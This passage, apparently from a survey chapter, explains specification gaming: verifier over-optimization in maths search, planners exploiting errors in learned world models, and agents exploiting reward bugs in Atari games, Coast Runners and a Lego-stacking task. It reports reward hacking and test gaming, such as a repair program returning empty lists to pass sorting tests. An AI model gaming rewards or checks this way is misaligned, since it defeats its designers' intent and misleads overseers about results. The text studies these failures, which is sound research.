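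The last row shows their own remedy. The program proposes one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on its step score and predicted outcome. After five rejections, it draws one of the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy averaged 63.1 per cent over five test sets, compared with 60.7 for the best competing method and 46.0 for beam search with step scores. Yu and colleagues had also found that some randomness helps. When their program drew partial solutions at random, favouring those with higher scores, it kept a workable one more often, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

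*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* instead penalizes similarity between the partial solutions that the program keeps. Similar solutions probably share the same scoring error, so a beam full of near-copies relies on what is effectively one score. If the program keeps two solutions, the penalty is $2B$ when they are identical and $1.41B$ when they are unrelated, where $B$ reflects how unreliable the scores seem. With $B=0.5$, two near-copies that score 0.9 each have a combined score of about 0.8 after the penalty, while two unrelated solutions that score 0.9 and 0.7 have a combined score of 0.89, so the program keeps the unrelated pair.

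The paper reports average relative improvements of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary step-level search, but small sets of very hard problems inflate these figures. On one set of 30 problems, a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent correct is an 88 per cent improvement but only two or three more problems solved. On GSM8K and a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +4.4 percentage points. The gain is modest but useful, since the method needs no extra training and adds less than 1 per cent to the running time.

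### Whether the verifier's score is the objective

For a mathematics problem, the natural stated objective is a correct answer. If the program picks a wrong solution although a correct one was among the candidates, the failure is an estimate error, because the verifier gave a higher score to the solution that does worse on that objective. In the SciQA results, the search with step scores was right on 44.8 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote over its finished solutions was right on 62.1 per cent. For at least 17 per cent of the questions, then, the search found a correct answer but the verifier gave a higher score to a wrong one.

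The error is harder to classify when the program drops a correct partial solution. If the verifier would have ranked the finished version first, dropping it was a search error. Otherwise, it was another estimate error. Yu and colleagues found a hint that both occur. When they let the language model finish each partial solution once and had the same verifier score the result, the program kept a workable candidate 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points more often. Some of the discarded solutions would therefore have done better if the verifier had scored them when complete.

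If the developers instruct the system simply to maximize the verifier's score, the failure is instead objective-driven, because the wrong answer scores higher on the stated objective than the correct one. This description of the objective fits best when no answer key exists, as with a chatbot whose only written standard of helpfulness is its reward model. It also fits when developers train a language model against a verifier's score rather than only using the score to choose among answers.

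Developers who have an answer key can plot accuracy against N and stop at the peak. Without one, they can plot only the verifier's score, which keeps rising while the answers get worse. Human ratings help, but people can also overrate bad answers. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that only appeared to grasp a ball. Their experiment could not detect this kind of failure because it treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

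## Plans that succeed only in a learned world model

Researchers can check a robot's plan more directly than a language model's answer, by carrying it out and seeing where the robot ends up. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) did this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* after every round of search by a planner that used a learned world model. On one task, the plans solved 56 per cent of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39 per cent after 30, although the model predicted that the later plans would end closer to the goal.

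### Planning by repeated sampling

In these experiments, the world model's encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and a second network predicts how the features, rather than the image itself, will change after the next five actions. The user supplies an image of the goal. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance between the final predicted features and those of the goal image, so a low cost means the model predicts that the plan will work.

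The standard planner for such models is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, it works as follows.

1. Draw 300 random action sequences, each 25 actions long, from a probability distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict the cost of each sequence.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the distribution to those 30, so that the next samples fall near them.
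5. Repeat for 30 rounds and return the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

A related planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), averages all the samples and gives more weight to those with a lower cost.

Suppose a robot has to push a block 10 cm in a single action. Its world model predicts that the block moves exactly as far as the push, but the block actually slides twice as far. The planner tries five pushes per round and keeps the best two.

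| Round | Pushes tried (cm) | Kept | Plan | Predicted miss | Actual miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5, −2, 1, 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 7, 9 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7, 7.5, 8, 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8.8, 9.2, 9.6, 10, 10.2 | 10, 10.2 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

After one round the plan is perfect, but only because the planner has not yet found the push that scores highest in the model. Each further round raises the plan's score in the model but makes the plan work less well in the actual environment.

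### More search, worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran CEM on three tasks with world models that other researchers had released. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They used 148 problems for Wall and 200 each for TwoRoom and Cube.

| Task | Success at the best round | Success after 30 rounds | Solved problems later lost |
|---|---|---|---|
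| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 52% |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 7% |

Over the 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200. On Wall, running the search for 60 rounds lowered success further, to 0.28. Tripling the samples per round instead gave 0.45 on Wall and 0.59 on Cube, neither significantly higher than with the usual budget.

The last column counts a problem as solved if the plan from any round solved it, and as lost if the final plan failed. This count is generous, because each problem has 30 chances to be solved and a plan near the edge of the goal may succeed in some rounds and fail in others. On Wall, 122 problems were solved at some point and the final plans solved 58 of them, but no single round solved more than about 83. A stricter comparison, between the best round and the last, still shows a large decline on Wall, but a decline of only 3 or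 4 percentage points on the other two tasks.

The planner's stated objective is to end close to the goal image, and carrying out a plan shows how well it meets that objective. On Wall, the cost measured in the simulator reached its minimum at about round 11 and then rose, while the predicted cost kept falling. In all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a successful plan with the failing plan that replaced it, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan. The search therefore replaced successful plans because of errors in the model's cost estimates.

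The predicted costs became less useful as the search went on. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a given round on Wall and compared their predicted and actual costs. On average, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their actual costs at round 10, but 44 per cent did at round 20, so the planner was by then choosing mostly based on the model's mistakes. This is the optimizer's curse again, with each round starting from the previous round's winners.

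Researchers have compared plans that succeed only in a learned world model to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized until a network misjudges them. As an illustration, they optimized a mosaic of colour blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99.

The problem is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, using three released models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Of the problems that an earlier plan solved, the table gives the share that the final plan failed to solve.

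| World model | Planner | Solved problems later lost |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | CEM | Wall 52%, PushT 0%, PointMaze 0% |
| DINO-WM | MPPI | Wall 68% |
| LeWM | CEM | Reacher 47%, Cube 16%, PushT 8%, TwoRoom 7% |
| LeWM | MPPI | Cube 17%, TwoRoom 7% |
| JEPA-WM | CEM | Wall 14%, PushT 6% |
| JEPA-WM | MPPI | Wall 32% |

Seven combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. The same planner with the same kind of world model lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PointMaze, so a long search does harm only when the model has an error that the search can exploit.

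### Why the obvious safeguards fail

Some of the failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data, so one remedy is to clip every action to the range in that data. On Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52 to 37 per cent and raised final success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, where only 3 per cent of actions were out of range, the share stayed at 16 per cent and success fell slightly. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions in a way that the model mispredicted.

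Another idea is to use one of several published novelty scores to reject plans whose predicted future looks unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues measured how well such scores distinguish failing plans from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. A standard score, the distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example, got 0.47 on the Wall task and 0.46 on the Cube task. The best of the other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63. Scores based on the size of the actions did no better than 0.63 on either task.

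Novelty scores fail because they are computed from the prediction, which the planner has optimized. A failing plan's predicted ending looks like a real success. On Wall, all but one of these endings were as close to the training data as a real image would be. The world model is wrong about whether the actions lead to that ending, and this error can't be seen in the ending itself.

Stopping early helps more, but even when stopped at the best possible round, which developers would not know in advance, CEM solved only 56 per cent of the Wall problems. Tian and colleagues also trained four more predictors and penalized plans on which the five disagreed, a common remedy in reinforcement learning. This raised success to 61 per cent.

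### Reading the actions back

Their own remedy uses the fact that a plan contains both actions and predicted states, which ought to match. They trained a small network on the world model's training data to look at two consecutive states and work out which actions connect them. When the planner considers a candidate, this network reads the actions back from the predicted states. Tian and colleagues call this a round-trip check and add the mismatch to the cost:

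$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\, r(a).$$

Here $\hat c(a)$ is the predicted cost of plan $a$, $r(a)$ is the mismatch, measured as the average squared difference between the planned actions and those read back, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a mismatch of 0.9, while a good plan has 0.5 and 0.1. Without the check, the planner picks the bad plan. With $\lambda=0.5$, the totals are 0.65 and 0.55, so it picks the good one. The check only has to penalize bad plans enough, on average, to outweigh the model's mistaken preference, even if it can't identify them reliably.

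The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same place, just as steps of 1, 2 and 3 metres cover the same distance as steps of 3, 2 and 1. Only the sum of the five actions can therefore be worked out from the states. On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sum explained 96 per cent of the sum's variation, while one that predicted the individual actions did no better than guessing their average. On Wall, an earlier method that compared individual actions raised success to 0.64, and the version that compares sums reached 0.76.

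| Task | One plan, CEM | One plan, with check | Replanning, CEM | Replanning, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In the last two columns, the agent plans again after carrying out a plan, so it can recover from a bad one. With replanning, the check improves success on Wall only a little, partly because the usual procedure for that task stops each search after 10 rounds, just before CEM's plans begin to get worse. A benchmark that reports only success with replanning would hide the problem. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, the check raised the success rate of a single plan from 0.56 to 0.94. It adds at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time.

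The check brought no significant gain to planners that rarely lost problems they had already solved, and success sometimes fell, in one case from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to those planners. When they doubled the search to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on the Wall task but barely changed on the other two. The check's penalty is part of the score that the planner minimizes, so a longer search may find plans that satisfy the check and still fail.

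### A mistake in the training data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the released data. Each training example contains images of the agent and a record of its position. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The world model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the planner chooses actions that are too large.

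Ordinary testing did not reveal this because the model's error on held-out data was normal, as one would expect if those data contain the same wrong positions.

Correcting the positions and training the model a little further raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the share of lost problems from 52 to 5 per cent. The extra training alone can't explain the gain, because in a comparison on 50 problems, the same training gave a success rate of 0.42 with the original positions and 0.84 with the corrected ones. The planner and its objective stayed the same, which confirms that the fault on Wall was in the estimate. The round-trip check achieved most of the same improvement without anyone needing to know that the positions were wrong.

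### Why almost any error can mislead

Wall had one unusually large error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that much smaller errors can also put plans in the wrong order. It adapts the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues, but keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, meaning two accounts of what happens after each action. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if the transition model $T$ is correct. The true dynamics $T$ and a learned model $\hat T$ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

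$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi)<J_{\hat T}(\pi').$$

In other words, the model prefers the worse of the two policies.

The simplest result applies when a policy can choose randomly between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen one. Suppose no policy is better than another in the model but worse in reality. Then the model and reality share a best policy and a worst one. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise. Its value rises steadily with $\lambda$ in both the model and reality, so any other policy $\pi$ has the same value as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ in reality and the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$ in the model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ in one and worse in the other, which contradicts the assumption.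 So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the ranking of policies is the same in the model as in reality.

Skalse and colleagues had used this argument for rewards, and it applies unchanged to world models. They had also proved a stronger theorem for policies that make a fresh choice at every step. If a set of policies includes every slight variation of at least one of its members, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. That proof relies on the total reward being proportional to the reward function, but the total has no such simple relationship to a transition model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead bases its proof on small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the value in reality and lowers it in the model, the two disagree. If no policy has such a change, they must rank all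 policies alike. The theorem still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is a different, non-trivial reward that is safe to use as a proxy. (The newer paper adds a condition that they needed for the proof but did not state.) World models have no such guarantee. In one counterexample with two states and three policies, every possible transition model ranks the policies the same way, so no distinct safe model exists.

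The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking by keeping the true dynamics and constructing a second reward that favours the policy ranked higher under the faulty model. This explains why the two failures look similar from outside. They still need different repairs, since rewriting the reward on Wall would not have corrected the positions.

Like hackability, exploitability means only that exploitation is possible, and the two policies that the model misranks may differ negligibly in value. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and counts a disagreement only if the policies' values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and the real environment.

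### How far ahead an inaccurate model can plan

With a tolerance, there is a horizon within which planning is safe. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, over all states and actions. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. No disagreement larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as this horizon is at most

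$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a model that is never off by more than 1 percentage point and a tolerance of one step's full reward, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so

$$H=\frac{2+\sqrt{400}}{2}=11.$$

The discount factor can then be at most about 0.909. A rougher rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives a planning horizon of 10 steps. Under this rule, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

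The formula is exact in the worst case. In one example, a machine gives 1 point per step until it breaks. It has a safe lever and a risky one, which has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the machine on each pull. The world model swaps the two levers, so a planner that follows it pulls the risky one. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe lever is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so the planner loses exactly 1 point. At a discount factor of 0.99, which is an effective horizon of 100 steps, the levers are worth 100 and about 50 points, so the same model error loses about half the total.

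Most errors do far less damage than this. The paper compares two faulty models of a small three-state problem at a discount factor of 0.9. The model with the larger prediction error, 0.81, could cause a disagreement of at most 0.66 points among the policies considered, while the model with an error of 0.64 could cause a disagreement of up to 4.35 points. The formula would have allowed more than 8 points in both cases. The size of a model's errors therefore limits the harm they can do but is a poor predictor of the actual harm, which depends on whether the errors change the order of the plans.

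*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier, statistical argument for short horizons. It distinguishes the horizon on which designers judge a system from the one the system uses to plan. Planning with a shorter horizon can only save computing time if the model is perfect, but it can produce better behaviour if the model is learned from limited data, even when designers judge that behaviour on the longer horizon.

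They explain this as a form of overfitting, in which a procedure with too many options picks one that fits the noise in its data. With a horizon of one step, only the immediate reward matters, so if there are no ties, the same single policy is optimal under every transition model. As the horizon grows, more policies could be optimal under some transition model. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more chances to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model.

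Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss that holds with high probability. Writing $H_0$ for the effective horizon that designers care about, $h$ for the one used in planning and $R_{\max}$ for the largest reward per step, it becomes

$$\text{loss}\le R_{\max}\big[(H_0-h)+2h^2u\big].$$

The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards. The second is the loss from trusting the model, where $u$ measures the uncertainty left by the data and halves when the amount of data quadruples. If $H_0=100$ and $u=0.01$, the bound is lowest at $h=25$. Four times as much data lowers $u$ to $0.005$ and moves the minimum to $h=50$. These figures treat $u$ as independent of $h$, although $u$ grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. In experiments on small random problems, the best planning horizon was also often shorter than the true one and grew with the amount of data.

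*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) refines the bound to account for the problem's structure. For example, a short horizon reduces performance only slightly when the system's actions hardly affect what happens next. The results also suggest that short horizons are especially useful when the system can observe only part of its surroundings, as is the case for most robots.

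Learned world models show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon of a CEM planner that normally looks 6 steps ahead and replans after every step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at 6 steps.

A short horizon therefore replaces one estimation error with another, because the planner ignores some real rewards in order to ignore unreliable predictions. Here it protects against flaws in the model, whereas in MONA it protected against a flaw in the reward. However, it would not have prevented the decline on Wall, where the horizon was fixed at 25 actions and the plans got worse because the search ran for more rounds.

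### Whether choosing the top-rated plan is the mistake

Skalse and colleagues concluded from their theorems that designers must restrict the available policies, limit the optimization, or use something other than rewards. Some alignment researchers go further and argue that choosing the top-rated plan is itself the design flaw.

These researchers point out that with only 10 possible actions per step, there are $10^{25}$ plans of 25 steps, and the optimizer's curse is strongest with so many candidates. Choosing a simpler goal doesn't remove the problem. A planner that is supposed to plant five flowers still relies on some procedure to predict whether a plan will lead to planted flowers, and that procedure will wrongly predict success for some plan. Since even trivial goals have this problem, the researchers conclude that it comes from maximizing ratings rather than from the goals.

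They would prefer a system that cares about the flowers and uses ratings only as a tool. Such a system would have a reason to avoid errors in its own judgement, while a system that cares only about the rating has none, because an overestimate is as good to it as a real success. Similarly, a person with a free afternoon thinks of three or four things to do and picks the one that sounds best. She doesn't search through every possible afternoon for the one that would most impress her, and if she knows that she judges badly when tired, she waits until morning to decide.

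Other researchers blame the objective that the system maximizes. A planner follows the reward function its programmers wrote, even if they intended something else, and nobody yet knows how to write one that a powerful planner could safely pursue. On this view, weaker optimization would not solve the problem, because a system that gives no weight to human welfare can do great harm without maximizing perfectly. A system with the right aims could be safe even if it planned well.

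They also doubt that the alternative avoids the problem. Someone has to train the system to care about flowers, and the training may make it care about something slightly different, such as colourful flower beds. The system would then pursue plastic flowers with all its ability, without treating this as an error. Considering only a few plans doesn't help by itself either, since the process that generates them may favour the wrong ones.

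Defenders of the alternative reply that slightly wrong values need not be disastrous, because the system doesn't search for the cases where they are most wrong. People's values are imperfect too, and this usually does little harm. Critics answer that the system still acts on these values in everything it does, so the outcome depends on how wrong they are. They add that a procedure for rating plans only has to be good enough that the planner can't exploit it, and that it could improve over time and mark down suspicious plans. But marking down every unfamiliar plan would also exclude new ideas, which are a main reason to use search, and developers would be tempted to relax the rule.

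The two sides are partly concerned with different failures. Overrated plans are estimation errors, while a reward function that leaves out human welfare is a bad objective. Wall involved only estimation errors, and its results favour correcting the estimate over weakening the search. CEM failed there even though it returns an average of good plans rather than strictly maximizing. Stopping it at the best round gave a success rate of 0.56, while correcting the model and running the full search gave 0.82. But these were 25-step plans in small simulated rooms, and the case against choosing the top-rated plan is about planners that can search vastly more possibilities. The drop from 0.76 to 0.65 when the search with the round-trip check ran twice as long is slight evidence that a repair good enough for one planner may not be good enough for a stronger one.

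## Learning algorithms that settle for easy points

A learning algorithm can end up with a bad behaviour even when its scores are accurate, because it finds that behaviour early and stops improving. This differs from the Wall task, where a planner moved from working plans to failing ones because its world model overrated the failing ones. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories of evolutionary algorithms that surprised their users in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and remarked that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing what the experimenter wanted. If so, some specification gaming depends on which behaviours are easy to reach as well as which score best.

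### How a search gets stuck

A local optimum is a behaviour that scores better than every similar behaviour but worse than some very different one. An algorithm that improves in small steps can get stuck there, because every small change lowers the score. To escape, it has to explore by trying actions that currently look worse.

The classroom tool *Q-Learning Lab* gives a case small enough to calculate. The program starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps away and gives 10 points, while two pits are only four steps away. Each earlier step costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. If students make a pit worth $P$ points, the two destinations are worth

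$$V_{\text{goal}}=0.95^7\cdot 10-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{6}0.95^k\approx 6.38,\qquad V_{\text{pit}}=0.95^3P-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{2}0.95^k\approx 0.857P-0.285.$$

These are equal at $P\approx 7.77$. A 5-point pit is worth only 4.00, but random wandering reaches a pit much sooner than the goal, and falling in ends the episode. Once the program has learned the way to the pit, it needs several lucky random moves to get past it and find something better.

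An evolution strategy explores by making random changes to a whole policy and keeping those that raise the total score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple version from the 1970s to train neural networks on eight Atari games. Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and chose joystick moves from the screen image. The algorithm repeats four steps.

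1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add random noise to the numbers in each.
2. Have each copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the top 50.
4. Average those 50, giving more weight to the higher-ranked ones, to get the next network.

The copy ranked $i$ gets a weight proportional to $\ln 50.5-\ln i$, so the top copy gets 8.2 per cent of the total. Only rank matters, so a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by a single point. This makes it hard to leave a local optimum. If one copy finds a much better behaviour and the other 49 stay near the old one, the next network moves only about 8 per cent of the way towards the new behaviour, and the following round may lose it.

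Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared this algorithm with an evolution strategy from OpenAI, which uses the ranks of all the copies to estimate which direction raises the score. They ran each strategy three times on each game, then had every final network play that game 30 times for evaluation.

### The submarine that runs out of air

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. In most runs of both strategies, the agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right, occasionally hitting an enemy, until the oxygen ran out.

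| Average score in Seaquest | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 2,850 | 1,203 | 947 |
| OpenAI's strategy | 1,424 | 1,040 | 960 |

A submarine that surfaces can keep shooting and earn more points for hitting enemies, so those points are not to blame for the failure. The best run used the same kind of network as the worst and scored three times as much. The failure is therefore optimizer-driven, and it is a search error because the algorithm ranks networks by their score in one game, which would nearly always put the best run's network ahead of the worst run's.

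Longer training substantially helped only one of the simple strategy's three runs. After a fifth of the training time, all three scored between 1,171 and 1,307. By the end, one scored far above that range and the other two were still within or below it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe that the submarine's behaviour is a local optimum, easy to reach and hard to leave because it scores much better than random play. They saw the same thing in the driving game Enduro, where the car accelerates down the middle of the road and bounces off its rivals. They report no direct test of this explanation, such as starting a run from a network that already makes the submarine surface and checking whether it continues to do so.

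### A million points from a bug

In Q\*bert, a character hops between platforms and tries to complete each level while avoiding enemies. The simple strategy averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points in its three runs, while OpenAI's strategy averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300.

The highest average score comes from a bug. The network completes the first level of Q\*bert and then hops around seemingly at random. For reasons nobody has explained, the game does not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and even the developers of another version of the game had not known about the bug.

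The same network got a low score in 22 of its 30 evaluation games and nearly a million in each of the other eight, though the games differed only in how they began. No game's score was close to the average of 263,242.

The designers wanted the program to play through the levels, but exploiting the bug earns a far higher score, even with 22 failures in 30 attempts. This makes the failure objective-driven. Luck determined whether the fault in the objective had any effect, since two other runs with the same settings missed the bug. Judged by the score alone, missing it was a search error, and that error kept those two runs from exploiting the bug. One discovery in three runs is very weak evidence of how often this search would find the bug, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent.

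The simple strategy also found a suicide loop. The character waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the character loses a life but earns enough points to gain it back, but Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. Either way, the network can repeat the trick until the time limit of 100,000 frames.

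The loop is harder to classify because Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't identify the run that produced it. If it came from one of the two lower-scoring runs, it earned at most 16,673 points, well below the 24,000 that other programs had reached, so the search settled on an inferior strategy. Without a time limit, though, the loop would eventually outscore any program that sometimes runs out of lives, and the problem would be the objective rather than the search.

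### What else differed

Evolution strategies and ordinary reinforcement learning usually train on different objectives, so these examples don't show that evolution strategies are more prone to such tricks. Many reinforcement learning programs clip rewards, so that an event worth 500 points and one worth 25 both count as 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they think this is why their networks pursued large ones, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the best network hit the mother ship every time it appeared. In Alien, the network picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where new enemies appear, but it didn't detect when the invincibility ended.

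They also let training games continue after a lost life, so that the networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. The suicide loop is one such strategy, and a program whose training game ends at the first death cannot learn that the life comes back.

The comparison between the two evolution strategies is fairer because both used the same networks and scores. The simple strategy did significantly better in 9 of 24 pairings and worse in 7. Runs of the same strategy also differed widely. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, the simple strategy's three runs averaged 106, 80 and 13 points. Three runs per game are enough to show that luck matters, but not that one strategy exploits faulty scores more than the other.

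### When going in circles pays

Like the submarine, the Coast Runners boat collects easy points and ignores the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average about 20 per cent more than human players.

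OpenAI also reports that circling scored higher than completing the course in the normal way could. The failure therefore comes from the objective, and a better optimizer would only have circled more efficiently. The comparison with human players is not enough to show this, since an expert might finish the race and still beat the human average by more than 20 per cent. As with the Tetris pause, a deeper search would not remove the behaviour.

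Circling was probably also easy to find. *AI Finds A Way* argues that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the track had no lagoon. Because circling scored well too, we can't tell from this case whether the score or the ease of finding it mattered more.

### Two accounts of the Lego brick

Krakovna and colleagues say the Lego arm's reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face. If so, flipping the brick over gives about the same reward as stacking it, because either way that face ends up roughly one brick above the table. (The flipped brick stands on its studs, so the face may be slightly higher.) Stacking requires the arm to grasp the brick, carry it, line it up and let go. Flipping is much easier, so a learner will usually find it first.

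The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), describes the reward differently. Random movements almost never stack two bricks, so the researchers also rewarded earlier stages of the task.

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table, which counts as a grasp | 0.25 |
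| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues mention the flip as one of several failures they met while designing these rewards. The arm flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, so a flip earned as much as a real grasp, but less than stacking. The researchers don't say which combination of rewards they were using at the time, and whether the arm was settling for easy points depends on that.

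| Reward in force | Flipping compared with the intended behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the bottom face | about the same as stacking | objective-driven |
| Grasping only | the same as grasping | objective-driven |
| Grasping and stacking | a quarter of stacking | optimizer-driven |

When grasping and stacking are both rewarded, an arm that flips the brick can earn at most $0.25\times150=37.5$ points in an episode of 150 steps. A further reward for carrying the brick towards the other one could at most double that to 75. Policies that reliably stack averaged more than 100 points. The wrong reference point would still be a fault in the reward, but only an algorithm that had not yet learned to stack would exploit it.

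In another, less ambiguous failure on their list, some agents held the brick in the air and never stacked it. They were stuck in a local optimum created by the reward stages meant to guide them, because lowering the brick ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose this gap lasts three steps. The agent loses 0.75 points, then recovers them in a single step of stacking, which earns 1 point instead of 0.25. The total reward strongly favours stacking, but an agent that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss.

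Popov and colleagues then kept the rewards and changed the exploration, by starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.

| Rewarded stages | All episodes start with both bricks on the table | Some start with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | no progress | no progress |
| Grasping, stacking | slowly learns to grasp | some agents learn to stack |
| Reaching, grasping, stacking | grasps sooner but gets no further | better |
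| All of these, plus rewards for getting closer | learns to stack | learns faster and more reliably |

The third row shows an algorithm settling for easy points. The agents got no further than grasping, although stacking earned four times as much reward. When episodes began at random points along successful attempts by an already trained controller, all ten agents learned to stack within a million steps, even when only stacking was rewarded.

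That last result suggests that the two kinds of failure are linked. Designers reward intermediate stages largely because their algorithms explore poorly, and each added reward may measure the wrong thing. With better starting points, Popov and colleagues did not need the grasping reward that the flip had exploited. However, the method requires a person or program that can already do at least part of the task.

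### Ties

If two behaviours earn the same reward, the objective gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of hitting on the unwanted behaviour and a much smaller probability $q$ of hitting on the intended one, and the search keeps whichever it finds first. The unwanted one comes first with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Suppose each attempt finds an exploit with probability $p$ and the intended behaviour with probability $q$. An algorithm that settles on whichever it finds first will settle on the exploit with probability $p/(p+q)$. If $p$ is 10 per cent and $q$ is 0.1 per cent, this is 99 per cent, however long the search runs. A larger search budget helps only if the intended behaviour scores higher than the exploit and the search keeps the best result. The chance of finding the intended behaviour in $N$ attempts is then $1-(1-q)^N$, which is about 10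 per cent for 100 attempts and 99 per cent for 5,000.

The test therefore counts a tie as objective-driven, since even a perfect optimizer could choose either behaviour. But such a tie is a mild fault, because any small bonus for the intended behaviour breaks it. For the Lego arm, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the two bricks line up.

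When a reward depends only on the result, a shortcut often earns as much as the intended solution. Lehman and colleagues describe an algorithm that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so a program that always returned an empty list passed just like a correct one. In a StarCraft II experiment that *AI Finds A Way* recounts, agents were supposed to learn to win small battles. Instead, they left the area that the training software controlled, which handed their army to the game's own, fairly competent AI. A victory earned the same reward either way, and leaving the area was much easier than learning to fight.

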